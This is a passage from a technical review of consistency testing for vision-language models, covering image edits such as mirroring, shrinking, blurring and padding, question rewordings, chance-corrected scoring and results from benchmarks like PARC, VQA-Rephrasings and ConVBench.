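Leaving out position questions avoids false alarms but also hides a common error. *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?* (2026) mirrors the photos for 383 left-right questions. Qwen2.5-VL-3B gave the same answer to a photo and its mirror image 46% of the time, mostly because it answered "left" to both. Mirroring switches the correct answer, so one answer in each of these pairs was wrong, but an invariance test would have counted every pair as consistent.

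An equivariance test catches this error, but the tester needs a reliable way to work out the new answer. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) selects samples whose correct answer is "left" or "right" and updates that answer for the mirrored image. Because this method sorts by the answer instead of the question, it finds position questions however they are worded, but it misses yes/no questions such as "Is the cup to the left of the plate?"

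Wang and Ling (2025), in *SVQA-R1*, instead asked GPT-4o to rewrite each question and answer for the mirrored image. With a simple prompt, GPT-4o tended to swap "left" and "right" mechanically, which produced many contradictory pairs. Wang and Ling then added an instruction to check the left-right relation and correct any errors, and they report that most of the resulting pairs were sound.

Uscidda, Tintore Gazulla and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Interrogation*, avoid the need for sorting by generating the questions from templates, as CARETS does. Each is a true/false question about objects marked in a photo. It asks whether one object is further left than another, closer to the camera, larger, or closer to a third object. For these questions, the effect of every edit is known in advance:

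- Colour changes, and crops that keep every annotated object fully visible, preserve all answers.
- A mirror flip reverses the answers to left-right questions and preserves the rest.
- Swapping the two objects in the question reverses the answer, and so does replacing the relation with its opposite, such as "closer" with "further".

When the program combines several edits, the correct answer changes only if an odd number of them reverse it. For example, mirroring a photo and replacing "left" with "right" in the question leaves the answer the same, because the two reversals cancel out.

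The reversals are valid only if there are no ties. If two chairs are equally far from the camera, "Is the first chair closer?" and "Is the second chair closer?" are both false. The researchers therefore excluded indoor pairs whose distances from the camera differed by less than 0.3 metres and set similar limits for the other comparisons. They also excluded objects that overlapped too much.

The crops normally keep 70–100% of the image, though one published example goes down to 50–60%. They don't change the answers because the questions compare marked objects with each other, but they could change the answer to a question about position in the frame. For example, cropping away the right-hand 40% of the street photo leaves the cyclist fully visible but moves them from the left half of the picture to the right half.

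### Training on known reversals

Uscidda and colleagues reward a model when its answers to the original and the variant have the expected relation, without using the correct answers. The model answers each version eight times, and the method pairs answers across the two versions to produce as many violations as possible. Suppose the two correct answers should be opposites, and the model answers "true" five times to the original and four times to the variant. The method can form four pairs in which both answers are "true" and three in which both are "false", so only one of the eight pairs is rewarded. For a model that guesses at random, the expected reward with K answers per version is about 1/√(πK), or 0.20 for eight answers. With random pairing it would be 0.5.

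This training, which uses no labels, raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average accuracy on the four kinds of question from 63.4% to 76.8%. Training with labels raised it to 79.6%. When the researchers trained one model on all four kinds together, it reached 83.8% without labels and 86.5% with them. With 20% of the labels wrong, labelled training reached 82.6%, slightly below the 83.8% achieved without labels. Training on indoor photos also improved accuracy on street scenes. On the kind of question used in training, accuracy there rose by an average of 14.7 points without labels and 15.6 with them.

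These gains are much larger than ConsistRoll's, but the results are not comparable. Uscidda and colleagues trained and tested on the same few kinds of spatial question, while Zou and colleagues trained on maths and logic problems and tested on a wide range of benchmarks.

The correct answer reverses in about half of the pairs, so a model that always answers "true" fails about half the time. If every edit preserved the answer, that model could earn the full reward, much as LLaVA-1.5 achieved perfect consistency on MM-R³ by calling an office a living room in every style.

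No combination of these edits can be used to detect a model that gets every answer backwards. If two correct answers have the expected relation, so do their opposites, and a model that always swapped left and right would receive the full reward. The training improved accuracy because the model started out right more often than wrong.

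## Shrinking and blurring: small text and fine detail

Shrinking or blurring a photo removes fine detail but leaves every object in place and hardly changes the colours. Unlike the blurred backgrounds in CARETS, these edits also affect the part of the image that the question is about. Whether the question can still be answered depends on how large the evidence is in the image, which a tester can rarely tell from the wording. "What is the street called?" is easy to answer if the sign fills the frame and impossible if the sign is two pixels high. A tester therefore has to measure the evidence for each question and set a separate limit on how much to shrink or blur the image. Measuring it in the file may not be enough, because many online services shrink an image again before the model receives it.

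### One edit, different losses

*VisualOverload* (Gavrikov, Lin and colleagues, 2025) contains 2,720 questions about 150 crowded paintings. Most of the scans had about as many pixels as a 4K screen (3,840 by 2,160). The researchers shrank the scans to four smaller sizes, the smallest with about 1/27 as many pixels, and tested several sizes of the open model InternVL3. Accuracy on questions about text rose strongly with resolution. Accuracy on questions about the whole scene, such as whether it is day or night, barely changed.

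Even the scene questions need individual checks, though. One question is whether there are animals in the scene. If the only animal is a small dog in a corner, the smallest version of the image may no longer show it.

For most other kinds of question, accuracy stopped rising at about 1,920 by 1,080 pixels. Gavrikov and colleagues attribute this to InternVL3, which divides an image into at most 12 squares of 448 by 448 pixels, plus a thumbnail. The squares hold about 2.4 million pixels in total, while the 4K versions have 8.3 million, so the model shrank the 4K versions to little more than half their width. It therefore processed the two largest versions of each painting at nearly the same size.

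Niu, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Native Visual Understanding*, sort whole benchmarks into those that need high resolution and those that need only the general meaning of an image. They compared versions of their own model, NativeRes-LLaVA, with different limits on image size:

| Benchmark | Questions about | 378 × 378 | 728 × 728 | 1,792 × 1,792 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InfographicVQA | Infographics | 30.0 | 41.5 | 61.0 |
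| DocVQA | Text in documents | 57.7 | 80.2 | 89.7 |
| TextVQA | Text in photos | 59.8 | 72.7 | 74.0 |
| ChartQA | Charts | 71.2 | 78.7 | 79.0 |
| POPE | Whether an object is present | 87.0 | 87.7 | 87.7 |

*Scores with three limits on image size, from Niu and colleagues.*

The extra pixels hardly helped with the object questions, but they helped on all four benchmarks that involve reading. TextVQA and ChartQA gained almost nothing beyond the middle size, presumably because most of their text was already large enough, while the other two kept improving. Knowing that a question involves text is therefore not enough to choose how far to shrink the image.

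Shrinking an image can also affect some questions about it more than others. In *Reading ≠ Seeing*, Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2026) showed models images of short texts and asked four multiple-choice questions about each text: its font, size, style (such as bold) and colour. When the images were shrunk to a quarter of their original size, the accuracy of GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash on font size fell to the 25% expected from guessing, although both had scored 50% or more in the main test. Their accuracy on colour stayed above 97%.

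The font-size result is weaker evidence of lost detail than it seems. Shrinking an image to a quarter of its height makes 48-point text look like 12-point text, so the original labels are wrong unless the researchers rescaled them too. GPT-5.2 also fell to the guessing rate on enlarged images, which lose no detail. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the models can judge size only within a narrow range of resolutions, but outdated labels could produce the same pattern. Questions about size belong in an equivariance test, where the expected answer scales with the image.

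Blur also affected some models much more than others. It lowered Gemini's accuracy over all four questions by 17.3 points, while Qwen3-VL-8B stayed between 46% and 53% under blur, noise, compression and rotation. Qwen had little accuracy to lose, since on undamaged images it scored almost 100% on colour but only 29–39% on the other three questions.

### An eye exam with printed codes

To set a limit, a tester needs to know the smallest detail a model can use. In *Know When to Zoom*, Vohra and Xu (2026) measured this for seven models from four companies with a test like an optician's letter chart. Each image shows a random five-character code in black on a small white label, with a thick red ring around it so that the model can find it. The codes use 22 letters and digits that are hard to confuse, and a model has to return all five characters exactly. A blind guess would succeed about once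 in five million attempts.

The researchers printed the codes at ten sizes, with capital letters from 4 to 128 pixels high, on plain grey canvases of four sizes. With 20 codes for each combination, every model saw 800 images per setting. For each canvas, they fitted a logistic curve to the share of codes that the model read correctly, using the logarithm of the letter height h. The curve can be written as

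p(h) = 1 / (1 + (h₅₀ / h)^b).

Here h₅₀ is the readable size, the height at which the model reads half of the codes, and b determines how steeply the curve rises around that point.

| Model and setting | 1,024 × 768 | 2,048 × 1,536 | 4,096 × 3,072 | 8,000 × 6,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 4.2 | 4.4 | 6.5 | 12.0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 4.7 | 4.8 | 8.1 | 14.4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, default | 4.2 | 4.4 | 7.5 | 13.2 |
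| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low | 4.4 | 7.2 | 13.2 | 26.7 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, default | 4.3 | 4.5 | 4 to 6 | Rejected |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, high | 4.2 | 5.0 | 8.5 | 15.7 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 5.4 | 6.2 | 9.0 | 15.1 |

*Readable size on each canvas, in pixels of the original file, from Vohra and Xu.*

The readable size is too low a limit for an equivalence set, because the model misreads half of the codes at that height. According to the formula, a model reads 94% of codes at twice the readable size if b is 4, and 99.6% if b is 8. Vohra and Xu report that many of their curves jump from few correct answers to nearly all correct between adjacent text sizes, so real curves are often steep. Twice the readable size is therefore a reasonable limit for clearly printed text.

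### The image that the model receives

Sonnet needs letters almost three times as high on the largest canvas as on the smallest, mainly because the service shrinks the larger one. Services measure images in tokens, the units that a model processes, and most tokens correspond to a small square of pixels. Vohra and Xu give these rules for the services they tested:

- Claude's service shrinks an image until its longer side is at most 2,576 pixels and it fits into 4,784 squares of 28 by 28 pixels. A photo of 4,000 by 3,000 pixels reaches the model at 2,212 by 1,659.
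- Gemini's service converts an image into at most 1,120 tokens by default. Google doesn't publish how many pixels each one covers, but the eye exam suggests that Gemini 3.8 Flash receives large images at about 2,300 to 2,600 pixels on the longer side.
- OpenAI's default setting keeps the image at full size but rejects it if it needs more than 30,000 squares of 32 by 32 pixels. The "high" setting shrinks it to at most 2,500 squares.
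- Qwen's host shrinks an image only if it needs more than 16,384 squares of 32 by 32 pixels.

Claude's service shrinks the largest canvas to about 28% of its original width, so letters 12.0 pixels high in the file are 3.3 pixels high when they reach Sonnet. On the second-largest canvas, letters shrink from 6.5 pixels to 3.5. The service doesn't shrink the two smaller canvases, where the readable sizes are 4.2 and 4.4 pixels. The four readable sizes are much closer together in the received images than in the original files, although they still differ by about a third.

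Vohra and Xu tested this explanation by also applying the smaller size limit of earlier Claude models. The newer limit keeps 1.74 times as many pixels along each side of a large image. If shrinking were the only cause, the readable size should therefore be 1.74 times as large under the old limit. On the largest canvas, it was 1.73 times as large for Haiku and 1.78 times for Sonnet. On the second-largest, it was about 1.55 times as large for both.

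The results for Qwen show that shrinking is not the whole explanation. Qwen's host leaves the three smaller canvases unchanged, yet the smallest text the model could read rose from 5.4 to 9.0 pixels across them. The text was equally sharp on each canvas, so this loss of accuracy is a weakness of the model, and a consistency test should count it.

The service's resizing can make a tester misjudge a variant. Suppose the original photo is 8,000 by 6,000 pixels and the variant is a copy at half the width and height. Claude receives both at 2,212 by 1,659 pixels, so the two images are almost identical and its answers will probably agree. GPT-6.1 Sol's default setting rejects the original, which needs 47,000 squares, but accepts the copy, which needs 11,750, so the tester would be comparing an error message with an answer.

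Cropping can even add detail. If the tester keeps only the middle half of the photo's width and height, Claude receives everything in the crop at twice its previous size. Claude may then correctly read a sign it couldn't read in the original, and an invariance test would count this as an inconsistency.

Vohra and Xu measured a similar effect with 601 questions about small details in large photos. They sent each photo whole, then as an overview with four or nine overlapping tiles that together cover the picture. The tiles raised accuracy by 11.1 to 14.5 points for the Claude and Gemini models. Sol's accuracy rose from 50.7% to 83.7%, largely because the default setting had rejected 215 of the whole photos.

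The tiles also helped with photos that had not been shrunk. Claude's service sends 304 of the photos to the model at full size, and on these the tiles raised Haiku's accuracy by 12.2 points and Sonnet's by 5.3. Vohra and Xu suggest that a small object is easier to recognise when it fills more of the image, which would explain why a crop can help a model even if it adds no pixels to the object.

A tester can check most of this in advance. The services report how many tokens they charge for, and for every eye-exam image they accepted, that number matched the one predicted from the rules.

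### Limits for the street photo

The invented street photo is 1,600 pixels wide. If it is 1,200 pixels high, all the default settings in the table should pass it to the model without shrinking it. Twice Sonnet's readable size on the smallest canvas is 8.4 pixels, which gives these limits:

| Question | Height in the original | At half size | At a quarter | Smallest safe scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
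| What is the route number? | 60 pixels | 30 pixels | 15 pixels | 8.4 / 60 = 14% |
| What is the street called? | 16 pixels | 8 pixels | 4 pixels | 8.4 / 16 = 53% |

*Invented example: limits on shrinking for two questions about one photo.*

As in the first table for this photo, the quarter-size copy is suitable for the route number but not for the street name. Even the half-size copy is just below the limit for the street name. With Qwen's larger readable size, the limits would rise to 18% for the route number and 68% for the street name.

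These figures are only a starting point. A photographed sign is harder to read than black print on a white label because it may be dirty, tilted or in shadow. But a street name is easier to guess from a few legible letters than a random code is.

Blur also needs a separate limit for each piece of text. If the tester allows a blur radius of up to one tenth of the letter height, the limit is 6 pixels for the route number but only 1.6 pixels for the sign.

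Answering questions about objects takes more resolution than reading text. Vohra and Xu built an automatic check that estimated whether a detail 16 pixels high would still be readable after the service resized the photo. If not, the check switched to a higher setting, tiles or a crop. The whole photo passed for at least 96% of the questions sent to Claude and Gemini, but accuracy was 11 to 14 points lower than with tiles. In V*Bench, one of the three question sets, half of the objects were at least 36 pixels across their shorter side, and tiles still raised those models' accuracy by 8 to 18 points.

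A few pixels may be enough to show that a bus is red, but not whether a cyclist is wearing a helmet. For questions about fine detail, the tester has to show people smaller and smaller copies of the image to find the size at which they can no longer answer.

### Enlarging and padding

A tester can also change the resolution without removing any detail from the file. At scales from 1.5 to 6 times the original, Schild and de Melo (2026), in *Can't Find Waldo*, either enlarged images by calculating new pixels from the neighbouring ones or placed them unchanged on a larger white canvas. They also tried software that sharpens images while enlarging them, but rejected it because it invented textures and other details.

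They tested ten models on 1,000 image-question pairs from five benchmarks and used two scores. The first, the Area Under the Scaling Curve (AUSC), covers only questions that the model answered correctly with the original image. If Acc(Tⱼ) is the share of these that it still answers correctly after edit Tⱼ, and there are M edits in order of size, then

AUSC = (1 / (M − 1)) Σⱼ ½ [Acc(Tⱼ) + Acc(Tⱼ₊₁)], for j from 1 to M − 1.

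For example, if a model keeps 90%, 80% and 60% of its correct answers at three sizes, its AUSC is the average of 0.85 and 0.70, or 0.775. The second score, the Prediction Variance Score (PVS), is the share of the model's initially incorrect answers that become correct after the edit.

| Model | Accuracy on originals | AUSC: enlarged | AUSC: padded in both directions | AUSC: padded in one direction | PVS: enlarged |
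|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 60.4% | 0.871 | 0.870 | 0.858 | 0.349 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 62.7% | 0.683 | 0.866 | 0.842 | 0.398 |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 49.9% | 0.777 | 0.719 | 0.569 | 0.475 |
| Pixtral-12B | 49.9% | 0.890 | 0.707 | 0.521 | 0.349 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 35.2% | 0.751 | 0.673 | 0.723 | 0.306 |

*Results for five of the ten models, with padded images centred on the canvas, from Schild and de Melo.*

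Pixtral did best with enlargement and worst with padding in one direction, while Qwen3-VL-8B did worse with enlargement. Padding in one direction creates a smaller image than padding in both, yet most of the models did worse with it. Schild and de Melo conclude that unusual image shapes are a bigger problem than the number of tokens. The white area itself doesn't seem to be harmful, since in a separate test all the models they tried did better when white replaced everything not needed to answer the question.

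The PVS ranged from 0.29 to 0.49 across all models and edits. Schild and de Melo go too far in inferring that many ordinary errors come from the way a model processes the image, not from an inability to answer the question. One of the five benchmarks, MME, has only yes/no questions, so switching away from a wrong answer is as weak as evidence there as it was on IV-VQA. They also point out that Llama answered half of the originals incorrectly but only 11.4% of the questions incorrectly under every condition. But with enough variants, even a model that guesses will be right at least once on most questions.

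To check equivalence, Schild and de Melo showed people the original and edited images side by side. They judged the vast majority of pairs equivalent, though enlargement had mildly blurred some images. However, people saw the files before the model's software resized them, and a padded file can lose detail when it is shrunk.

If a tester enlarges the street photo to five times its width, the letters on the sign become 80 pixels high. Claude's service then shrinks the 8,000-pixel-wide image, which reduces the letters to 22 pixels, still larger than in the original. If the tester instead places the original photo on a white canvas as large as the enlarged image, shrinking reduces the letters to 4.4 pixels, about the size at which Sonnet reads half of the codes. The route number shrinks to 17 pixels and is still easy to read. Padding is therefore safe for the question about the route number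 but doubtful for the one about the sign's letters, even though the file still contains every pixel of the photo.

Schild and de Melo list this kind of loss as one of three causes of failure, but their scores still count every lost answer against the model. LLaVA-1.5, for example, receives images at only 336 by 336 pixels. At that size, the street sign would be about 3 pixels high even without padding, and doubling the width and height of the canvas would halve that.

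### Whose eyesight sets the limit

The limit of 8.4 pixels reflects how well one particular model can make out small details. It helps predict where that model will fail, but it is a poor way to decide which variants are equivalent, because a model that makes out less detail would get an easier test. For instance, Qwen's limit of 10.8 pixels would exclude variants that Sonnet has to pass. The correct answer depends on what the image shows, so a better standard is whether a careful person can still work out the answer from the image.

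The brief glimpses that Hu and colleagues allowed are enough to recognise a car but not to read a small sign, so for questions about text, people should have unlimited time and be able to enlarge the image.

If the aim is to test a service as customers use it, people should judge the uploaded file, because a customer who uploads a photo of a legible sign can reasonably expect an answer. If the aim is to test the model, they should judge the image after the service has resized it. A tester can reproduce the resized image for Claude and OpenAI but can only estimate its size for Gemini.

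The simplest solution is to keep every file within 1,024 by 768 pixels, a size that all the services in the eye exam appear to leave unchanged, so that the two versions are the same. At that size, the letters on the street sign are about 10 pixels high, and the tester can shrink the image to 840 pixels wide before the letters fall below 8.4 pixels.

### When the detail is gone

Once the sign is too small or blurred to read, the correct answer to "What is the street called?" is that the image doesn't show enough detail to tell. An invariance test would then score guessing above the correct answer, as it would for the colour of the greyscale bus. With four options, a random guess matches the model's original answer a quarter of the time, but "can't tell" never does.

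If the answer format includes a "cannot tell" option, the tester can still use the variant in an equivariance test, where the correct answer changes from "Mill Lane" to "cannot tell". But the text must be clearly unreadable. In the eye exam, no model read any code correctly when the letters it received were less than half its readable size. For Sonnet and the street sign, that means letters below 2.1 pixels, or a copy at less than 13% of the original size. Between 13% and 53%, Sonnet may or may not be able to read the name, so it is safest to leave those copies, including the quarter-size one, out of both tests.

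Vohra and Xu added a "not enough detail" option to all 601 questions about photos and had every model state its confidence on a scale from 0 to 100. They then looked at the questions that a model answered correctly with tiles but incorrectly with the whole photo, most likely because detail was lost. The Claude and Gemini models chose "not enough detail" in 49–57% of these cases. The Claude models instead gave a wrong answer with a confidence of at least 70 in 5–9% of the cases, compared with 43–48% for the Gemini models.

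Not all of these cases involve lost detail. Some answers changed by chance, and each model had 8 to 37 questions that it answered correctly with the whole photo but incorrectly with tiles. Claude also received about half of the photos at full size, so "not enough detail" was sometimes a mistake because the detail was there. Vohra and Xu count that answer as wrong in every case, which is fair for a test of the whole service because the file contained the answer.

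The form of the question probably influences how often models guess. The models almost never claimed to have read printed codes that were far too small to read. For 98% of these images, Sonnet and Sol reported high confidence that the code was unreadable. Vohra and Xu suggest that multiple-choice questions encourage guessing because they always offer a plausible answer.

The surrounding scene can also supply a guess. Cheng, Wu and Chang (2026), in *When VLMs Trust Context*, generated 781 images in which a sign or label has a spelling mistake and the scene suggests the correct word, such as "ieopard" beside a leopard. They asked 15 models to read the marked text and recorded how often each one gave the expected word instead of the printed one. With clear text, the rate ranged from 8% to 59%. All 15 models did it more often when the researchers blurred the text, and four of them took the test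 at three strengths of blur:

| Model | Clear | Mild blur | Moderate blur | Strong blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 9% | 11% | 18% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12% | 10% | 23% | 43% |
| GPT-5.2 | 30% | 30% | 45% | 61% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B Thinking | 44% | 47% | 51% | 60% |

*How often models gave the expected word instead of the printed one, from Cheng and colleagues.*

The spelling mistakes help reveal when a model is guessing. If the sign beside the leopard were spelt correctly, a model could read "leopard" in the clear image and guess it in the blurred one. Its answers would agree and be correct, so it would pass even the strictest consistency test without having read the blurred sign. This risk is greatest for predictable text, such as the word on a stop sign, and smallest for text like the random codes in the eye exam.

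Cheng and colleagues replaced everything outside the marked text with grey and confirmed that the scene contributes to the guesses. With moderate blur, the share of images for which GPT-5.2 gave the expected word fell from 45% to 21%, and the rates for the other three models fell by 42–50%. The remaining cases may come from the models' knowledge of spelling or from misread letters.

Some of these guesses may have been reasonable. Cheng and colleagues did not fully check whether the blurred text was still legible, and they instructed the models to return only the text, which discouraged answers such as "I can't read it." If a sign beside a leopard is illegible, "leopard" is a sensible guess, but it isn't evidence that the word is still legible in the image.

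Comparing several models doesn't reliably expose such guesses, because different models can make the same one. On the clear images, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash gave identical answers for 474 of the 781 signs. Eighteen of these shared answers were wrong, and 16 of them were the word the scene suggested. Requiring Qwen3-VL-32B Thinking to agree as well excluded 165 correct answers but none of the 18 errors.

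## Rewording the question: when two questions ask the same thing

A tester can also leave the image alone and reword the question. Unlike cropping or blurring, this removes nothing from the image, but changing a single word can change the correct answer. Two differently worded questions can also have the same answer for one image and different answers for another.

### Same meaning, same answer or linked answers

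Two questions q and q′ have the same meaning if

A(I, q) = A(I, q′) for every image I.

"What does the label on the green bottle say?" and "What is written on the green bottle's label?" have the same correct answer for every image, so a tester can write the second without seeing any photo. To show that two questions differ in meaning, the tester needs only one image, real or imagined, for which the correct answers differ.

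Suppose a photo shows one green bottle, which is also the only bottle on a shelf. The questions "What does the label on the green bottle say?" and "What does the label on the bottle on the shelf say?" then have the same correct answer. In another photo the bottle on the shelf may be blue, so the tester has to check that the questions are equivalent for each photo, and again after every edit. After greyscale conversion, for example, "the bottle on the shelf" is still clear, but nobody can tell which bottle is green.

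Two questions are not equivalent just because their answers happen to match, as with the beach photo and the X-ray. Here, the tester can see, without reading the label, that both phrases refer to the same bottle. If the model gives different answers, the reason is harder to identify than with a plain rewording, because the model may have read a label correctly but chosen the wrong bottle.

Other pairs of questions belong in an equivariance test because their answers differ but constrain each other. If the answer to "What colour is the balloon?" is "red", the answer to "Is the balloon red?" must be "yes". If the first answer is "blue", the second must be "no". But a "no" to the second question doesn't determine the first answer, since the balloon could be any colour except red.

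### The first datasets: VQA-Rephrasings and ConVQA

Shah, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Cycle-Consistency for Robust Visual Question Answering*, had people write three rewordings of each of 40,504 questions from VQA v2. According to the paper's supplement, the writers saw the question and its correct answer but not the image. They couldn't know which other descriptions fitted the photo, which encouraged them to keep the question's meaning the same. The instructions ruled out shortening "What color are the plastic utensils?" to "What color are the utensils?", although the two questions have the same answer if all the utensils in the photo are plastic.

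Other people then checked the 121,512 rewordings and flagged 1.1% as invalid, and the writers replaced those. In MM-R³, the manual check rejected 7% of GPT-3.5's rewordings, though the two checks may have differed in strictness. If 7% of rewordings are faulty, about 20% of sets of three would contain at least one faulty rewording, compared with 3% of sets if 1.1% are faulty.

The resulting dataset, VQA-Rephrasings, has a consensus score, CS(k), which is the share of all groups of k wordings from a set in which the model answers every wording correctly. A model that gets three of the four wordings right scores 75% for k = 1, 50% for k = 2, 25% for k = 3 and 0% for k = 4. Pythia, which won a visual question answering competition in 2018, answered 54.2% of the rewordings correctly but got all four wordings right in only 39.5% of sets.

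ConVQA covers linked questions instead. In *Sunny and Dark Outside?!*, Ray, Sikka and colleagues (2019) built one part of the dataset with rules that turn each fact in a scene graph into several questions, such as whether a cup is white, whether it is black and what colour it is. This produced about 256,000 sets, and people cleaned a small test set. For the other part, people wrote questions that need common sense, such as knowing that a vegetarian pizza has no pepperoni. Some of these links are debatable, such as the one between a hot dog bun being processed and being unhealthy.

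A standard model of the time answered every question correctly in 36% of the rule-made sets and 26% of the human-written ones. After training on both kinds, it did so in 55% of the rule-made sets but only 25% of the human-written ones, so it had mostly learned the templates. *Logical Implications for Visual Question Answering Consistency* (2023) used a language model to infer such links between existing questions.

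### PARC's eleven changes

In *PARC*, Schmalfuss, Chang and colleagues (2025) compared changes to the question with changes to the image, and changes that keep the correct answer with changes that reverse it. They tested 22 openly available models, including the LLaVA-1.5 and InternVL2 families, on seven multiple-choice datasets. Six of these show two pictures side by side and ask questions such as "Which animal has longer fur?", with the options "Left" and "Right". The seventh, MMBench, has varied questions about single images, with an average of 3.7 options.

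The language model LLaMA3-70B reworded the questions, and the researchers checked the reversed ones by hand. They could change the correct answer through the image alone only when there were two pictures. They either swapped the pictures or replaced one so that the other became the correct choice. For instance, if an alpaca has longer fur than an otter, they replaced the alpaca with an animal that has shorter fur than the otter.

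PARC tests invariance with changes that keep the answer the same and equivariance with changes that reverse it. In the equivariance tests, any answer that differs from the original one counts as consistent.

### Correcting for chance

Raw scores from these tests are not comparable, because reversing a question can change how many options are correct. In PARC's example, an image shows a red pen, and the options are pen, notebook and cup. "Which object is red?" has one correct option, while "Which object is not red?" has two, so a random guess is twice as likely to be right on the second question.

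Schmalfuss and colleagues therefore rescale each score s by the score s₀ that random guessing would produce:

- (s − s₀) / (1 − s₀) if s is at least s₀
- (s − s₀) / s₀ if s is lower

The result is 1 for a perfect model, 0 for guessing and −1 for the worst possible score. Suppose a model answers 60% of questions like the first correctly and 75% of questions like the second:

| | "Which object is red?" | "Which object is not red?" |
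|---|---|---|
| Correct options | Pen | Notebook, cup |
| Accuracy from guessing | 33% | 67% |
| The model's accuracy | 60% | 75% |
| Corrected accuracy | 0.40 | 0.25 |

*The options come from PARC; the model's accuracy is invented.*

The model is 40% of the way from guessing to a perfect score on the original question but only 25% of the way on the negated one, even though it seems to handle the negation better. A model that ignored the word "not" and always chose the pen would score 1 on the original and −1 on the negation.

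On MMBench, the models had higher raw accuracy on questions with "not" than on the originals. The correction reversed this, giving an average of 0.14 with "not" and 0.57 without it. The corrected result matches the results on datasets with two options, where reversing the question leaves the chance of guessing correctly at 50%.

Consistency scores need the same correction for chance. With three options, two random answers agree a third of the time and differ two thirds of the time, so a guessing model would look twice as consistent when the answer is supposed to change as when it is supposed to stay the same.

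### Which changes did most harm

| Change | Correct answer | Accuracy | Consistency with the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.49 | |
| Question becomes an instruction | Same | 0.46 | 0.78 |
| Fewer words | Same | 0.45 | 0.73 |
| More words | Same | 0.42 | 0.63 |
| Blurred image | Same | 0.46 | 0.79 |
| Brightened image | Same | 0.39 | 0.63 |
| Image rotated by 90° | Same | 0.44 | 0.67 |
| "Not" added | Reversed | 0.39 | 0.35 |
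| "More" becomes "less" | Reversed | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Antonym, such as "shorter" for "longer" | Reversed | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Two pictures swapped | Reversed | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| One picture replaced | Reversed | 0.33 | 0.00 |

*Averages over 22 models, corrected for chance, from Schmalfuss and colleagues. The "more" to "less", swapping and replacement rows exclude MMBench.*

The models had much more trouble when the correct answer changed, as in the tests by Yuan and colleagues and Agarwal and colleagues. Antonyms were the most harmful change to the wording. On NYU-Depth V2, a dataset about which object is closer to the camera, the corrected consistency for antonyms was −0.34, which with two options means the models changed their answer only 33% of the time. In the other two thirds, they picked the same object as both the closer and the farther one.

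Awkward wording may explain some of the errors on questions with "not", such as "Which animal has not longer fur?" But it can't be the main reason reversed questions are hard, because antonym versions, such as "Which animal has shorter fur?", are natural English and produced worse results.

The models were least consistent when a picture was replaced. Their score of 0.00 means that they switched sides half the time, as if they were guessing. Replacing a picture also requires a new comparison, so a model that understands the question can still fail by misjudging the new picture. Swapping is a cleaner test because the pictures stay the same. When the pictures were swapped, the models switched sides in 73% of cases.

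Some of the losses on edits meant to preserve the answer could come from variants that change or remove it. Brightening can make two clouds almost equally white, so "Which cloud is more white?" would no longer have an answer. Rotating a single picture by 90 degrees changes the answer to "In the picture, which direction is the teddy bear facing?", one of the sample questions in PARC's rewording prompts. Schmalfuss and colleagues apply each edit to every question, as MM-R³ and MetaRA do with their fixed lists.

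They also combined changes to the wording with changes to the image. Turning the question into an instruction and brightening the image lowered consistency to 0.59, slightly below the 0.63 for brightening alone. Adding "not" and brightening the image lowered consistency to 0.26.

The most consistent model was InternVL2-40B, with an average consistency of 0.71. One version of CogVLM averaged only 0.02, and its corrected accuracy was −0.15. Its written answers often didn't match any of the options. When the researchers instead took the option it gave the highest probability, its accuracy rose to 0.35, close to that of several other models, so much of its apparent failure was a problem with the answer format.

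### Two questions about one event

Jing, Zhou and colleagues (2026) use a much broader idea of equivalence in *Be Consistent! Enhancing Robust Visual Reasoning in LVLMs with Consistency Constraints*. Their benchmark, ConVBench, pairs each of 686 images with two questions that they call logically equivalent. In one pair, the first question is whether a baseball batter has already hit the ball, and the second is whether the ball is flying towards or away from him. If he has hit the ball, it should be flying away.

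They define an equivalence relation over the questions about one image and call two questions equivalent if the image and the answer to one let someone infer the answer to the other. This condition excludes almost nothing, because anyone who has the image can usually answer both questions from it directly, even if the questions are unrelated. The batter example also doesn't work in both directions, since a ball that he missed would fly away from him too.

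The quality of the pairs therefore depends on how they were written and checked. A vision-language model wrote most of them from an image, its captions and the positions of its objects. The model was prompted to write a second question whose answer is hard to infer from the first answer alone but follows from that answer and the image together. People then compared every pair with the image, kept those that were correct and equivalent, corrected small errors and discarded the rest.

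ConVBench counts a pair as consistent if a model gets both answers right or both wrong, so the test needs labels for the correct answers. It also reports how often both are right. Most questions have two options, and on those a model that guesses would be consistent 50% of the time and right on both 25% of the time.

| Model | Consistent | Both right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 77% | 71% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75% | 71% |
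| ConVLM-7B | 73% | 67% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 71% | 59% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 53% | 33% |
| DeepSeek-VL2-tiny | 62% | 4% |

*Average results on ConVBench, from Jing and colleagues.*

DeepSeek-VL2-tiny looks more consistent than Qwen2.5-VL-7B only because it got both answers wrong in 58% of pairs. Guessing would get both wrong in about 25%. The researchers graded answers by matching text, so the model may often have been marked wrong because it answered in the wrong format, as CogVLM did in PARC.

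The researchers trained their own model, ConVLM, with one reward for consistent pairs and another for correct answers. The smaller version, ConVLM-3B, got both answers right in 64% of pairs, up from 33% before training. Without the reward for correct answers, it reached 62%. That training still relied on labels, because the consistency reward also depended on whether each answer matched the one GPT-4.1 had written. Uscidda and colleagues' training, by contrast, compared only the model's own answers.

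### Questions that share an image but not a meaning

Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, made four new questions for each of 540 images to vary the phrasing while keeping the image the same. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote them from different source material. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then rated how similar each new question was to the original, from 1 for entirely different to 5 for semantically equivalent. People checked the new answers and corrected the wrong ones.

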